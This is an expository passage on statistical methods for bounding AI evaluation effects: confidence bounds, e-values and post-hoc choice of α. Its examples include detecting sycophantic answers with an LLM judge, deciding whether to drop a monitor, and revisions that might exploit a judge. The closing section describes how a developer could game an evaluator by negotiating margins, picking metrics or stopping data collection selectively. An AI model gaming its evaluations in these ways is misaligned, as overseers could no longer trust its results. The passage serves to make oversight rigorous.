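1. For every possible departure Δ, test the null hypothesis that the true departure is at least Δ. Each test has level α.
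2. With α at 5% and the normal approximation, the test at Δ rejects when the observed departure plus 1.645 standard errors is below Δ. A test that rejects at one value of Δ therefore rejects at every larger value.
3. Report the smallest Δ at which the test rejects. This is the observed departure plus 1.645 standard errors.
4. The bound is wrong only if the true departure is at least as large as the bound. In that case, the test at the true departure has rejected a true hypothesis.
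5. That one test does so with a probability of at most α, so the bound is wrong with a probability of at most α.

The researcher doesn't need to know which test is at the true departure, because all the tests have the same error rate. The result is an ordinary upper confidence limit. If departures in both directions matter, inverting the two one-sided tests gives the smallest supported margin, which Ferrara reported in the study of introspection.

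The idea is almost as old as equivalence testing in medicine. According to Koobs and Koning, Westlake effectively proposed such a bound in 1976, but other statisticians soon recast the problem as a test against a fixed margin, and regulators adopted that test. Later papers recommended the bound only as an informal description of the data. Campbell and Gustafson likewise accept a confidence interval as a fallback but write that it "lacks the formalism of equivalence testing".

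Koobs and Koning reply that statistical procedures should be judged by the guarantees they give decision makers. They consider a decision maker whose loss from any given decision never falls as the true effect grows. If the true effect is below the bound, the actual loss can't exceed the loss calculated at the bound. This holds for every decision at once, including one made after looking at the data, so a single 95% guarantee covers readers with quite different losses.

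They also say that a test at a fixed margin is enough when the loss depends only on whether the effect is above or below that margin. They think this is rare, because researchers wouldn't find margins so hard to choose if real losses turned on a single value. That isn't conclusive, since researchers may struggle simply because nobody has told them what the losses are. An operator deciding whether to drop a monitor does have a break-even point, but it differs between operators, and a researcher who picks one margin can't test at all of them.

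Because of the condition on losses, an upper bound on a monitor's separability can justify dropping the monitor but not keeping it. The loss from dropping it grows with separability, while the loss from keeping it shrinks.

### One bound and three readers

Suppose a language-model judge scores answers for quality, and a study tests whether its scores separate 1,600 flattering answers from 1,600 frank ones. The observed AUROC is 0.513 with a standard error of 0.0102, so the study reports that the AUROC is below 0.53 with 95% confidence. Three readers use the result, and all assume that the scores fit the equal-variance Gaussian model.

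A chatbot operator wants to flag individual answers as flattering, and has the same costs and base rate as in the worked example for monitors. In that example, a classifier needed an AUROC of about 0.685 to break even at 1% false positives. The bound is far below that, so the operator can drop the idea. This conclusion depends on the Gaussian assumption. Without it, a classifier with a concave ROC curve and an AUROC of 0.53 could detect up to 7% of flattering answers at 1% false positives, which is more than the 5% needed to break even.

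An auditor who wants to know whether a model tends to flatter can average a judge's scores over 100 independent answers. Averaging raises the AUROC from 0.53 on single answers to 0.77, so the auditor can't dismiss the judge as useless.

A developer wants to use the judge to pick the best of 16 candidate answers, half of which are flattering, and would accept up to 55% of the picks being flattering. At an AUROC of 0.53 the share is 54.7%, just under that limit, so the developer can go ahead.

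If the study had reported only that the judge passed at ±0.05, the operator could still have drawn the same conclusion, but the developer could not have, because an AUROC of 0.55 would raise the share to 58%. The auditor would have learned only that the pooled AUROC is below about 0.90.

Readers can't judge from the bound alone whether 0.53 is small. Each reader had to supply a standard: a break-even point, a pooled AUROC worth having, or an acceptable shift. A study with 50 answers per class could have reported "below 0.61" with the same 95% guarantee. Reporting a bound moves the choice of margin from the researcher to the reader, and a reader who has no standard before seeing the result may be tempted to choose one that fits it.

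### Why browsing confidence levels breaks the guarantee

The guarantee requires α to be fixed in advance. In the example, the upper bound is 0.537 at 99% confidence, 0.530 at 95% and 0.522 at 80%. Calculating the whole curve and reporting whichever combination of bound and confidence level looks best would violate that requirement.

Suppose an analyst always reports that the AUROC is "below 0.53" and picks whatever confidence level the data allow. If the true AUROC is 0.53, every report is false, including those where a lucky sample lets the analyst claim 99% confidence.

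Hemerik and Koning (2024), in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, measure the damage from choosing a significance level after seeing the data by the ratio of the actual error rate to the stated one. In their example, the null hypothesis is true and a researcher may claim a level of either 0.005 or 0.05, picking the stricter one whenever the p-value allows.

1. The p-value is at most 0.005 with a probability of 0.005. The researcher then states an error rate of 0.005 but is always wrong, so the ratio is 200. This contributes 0.005 × 200 = 1 to the average.
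2. The p-value lies between 0.005 and 0.05 with a probability of 0.045. The researcher wrongly rejects at the 0.05 level, which contributes 0.045/0.05 = 0.9.
3. Larger p-values lead to no rejection and contribute nothing, so the average ratio is 1.9.

With an honest level fixed in advance, the average would be 1. If the researcher can choose any level at all, it is infinite.

Campbell and Gustafson treat choosing α from the data and choosing the margin from the data as the same problem, because for a given dataset each value of one corresponds to a value of the other. Koobs and Koning separate the two, because a bound read off the data keeps its guarantee unless α is also chosen from the data.

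E-values make such a choice possible. An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis, and the probability of getting 20 or more when it is true is at most 1/20. A common example is a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability density of the data under an alternative by their density under the null hypothesis. If the alternative is an AUROC of exactly 0.5 and the null hypothesis is a departure of at least Δ, the normal approximation gives

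e(Δ) = exp((Δ² − 2xΔ) / (2 SE²))

where x is the observed departure from 0.5. The bound at level α is the smallest positive Δ at which the e-value reaches 1/α.

A researcher may choose α after seeing the data. The reported bound is wrong only if the e-value at the true departure is at least 1/α. So if we score each report as 1/α when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, the score never exceeds that e-value. The e-value averages at most 1, so the score does too, however the researcher picked α. This average score is Hemerik and Koning's ratio. The method comes from Koning (2023), *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*.

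This guarantee is weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the levels that the researcher might report. Bounds reported at 99% confidence may be wrong more than 1% of the time, as long as bounds reported at other levels are wrong less often than those levels allow. The bounds are also looser, as the study of the judge shows.

| Confidence level | Ordinary upper bound, level fixed in advance | E-value bound, level chosen at any time |
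|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.522 | 0.535 |
| 90% | 0.526 | 0.538 |
| 95% | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| 99% | 0.537 | 0.547 |

When the observed AUROC is exactly 0.5, this e-value needs about 2.2 times as many outputs as the ordinary method to give the same 95% bound. Other e-values would need somewhat more or fewer. E-values are also useful when several teams study the same classifier, because the product of e-values from independent studies is also an e-value.

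Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, proves that e-values, unlike p-values, control risk even when someone defines the decision and its losses after seeing the data. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, show that rules for choosing α after seeing the data must be based on e-values to be good in a precise sense they define.

### Exclusion bounds in a study of changing judges

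Zhang and Yang (2026) derived margins from their data in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a study of what happens when a newer version of a language model replaces an older one as the judge of machine-learning research proposals. Their preregistration did not specify smallest effects of interest. For each result that might be null, they calculated the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would pass.

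Zhang and Yang call these margins "exclusion bounds" and explain that the bounds aren't declarations of equivalence. For example, giving the old and new judges the same background facts changed the gap between their scores by 0.060 standard deviations, and the data exclude a change of 0.143 or more. In another test, with only 33 proposals, the estimate was −0.082 and the bound was 0.427. They describe that result as inconclusive.

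Calling one bound informative and another inconclusive still requires some idea of which effects matter, and they don't put a number on it. One exploratory comparison in their list shows how a bound differs from a verdict of equivalence. It found an effect of 0.214 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.059 to 0.368. Like every other entry, it has an exclusion bound, in this case 0.344, but it would be odd to call the effect "equivalent at ±0.344" when its interval excludes zero.

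Zhang and Yang also had a language model revise 40 proposals over six rounds using a judge's feedback, to see whether the revisions would exploit that judge's quirks. In a 20-proposal comparison judged by models from another family, the feedback added 0.062 standard deviations over generic revision. The data rule out a gain of 0.262 or more, but Zhang and Yang note that gains of 0.10 to 0.25 remain possible.

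They warn that effects below the bound could accumulate over many generations of a pipeline. If each of ten generations added 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction, the total would be 1 standard deviation, although no single step would exceed the bound. The study didn't test whether effects accumulate. As with pooled scores, a bound on the total can't be derived from a bound on one step without working out how the steps combine.

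### When someone has to say yes or no

Suppose an AI developer wants an outside evaluator to accept that its simulated tests can't be told apart from real use. If the evaluator decides in advance to accept the claim only when the upper confidence bound on the classifier's AUROC is below 0.55, the decision is identical to a one-sided test at that margin. Either way, the claim passes 5% of the time when the true AUROC is 0.55. The developer can therefore report the bound instead of a test result without making the evaluator more likely to accept a false claim.

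The two practices differ if the evaluator has no limit in mind. The developer can report a bound of 0.575 and argue that this is small, and the evaluator may agree. With 1,000 transcripts per class, an evaluator who is persuaded to adopt a limit of 0.58 would accept a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.55 about 75% of the time. A margin fixed in advance prevents this negotiation, provided the developer didn't choose it.

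Campbell and Gustafson give a medical example of how interests can affect the standard. Many doctors were already using the cancer drug bevacizumab for an eye disease before a trial had shown that it was not much worse than the approved drug, which cost far more. Some critics called the trial's margin generous before the results were out. In such a case, people would probably disagree about the verdict whatever the trial found, but they could at least agree on the bound.

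Koobs and Koning recommend that regulators stop asking for tests at a fixed margin unless their losses depend on that margin. This advice suits a regulator that knows its losses and can apply them to any bound it receives, but it is riskier for one that would decide what it can tolerate only after hearing from the applicant.

A developer with a stake in the result could also try several metrics and report the one with the lowest bound, or keep collecting data until the bound falls below the evaluator's limit. Fixing the metric, the confidence level and the sample size in advance prevents both. If fixing the sample size is impractical, researchers can use Koobs and Koning's sequential e-values, which remain valid whenever data collection stops.
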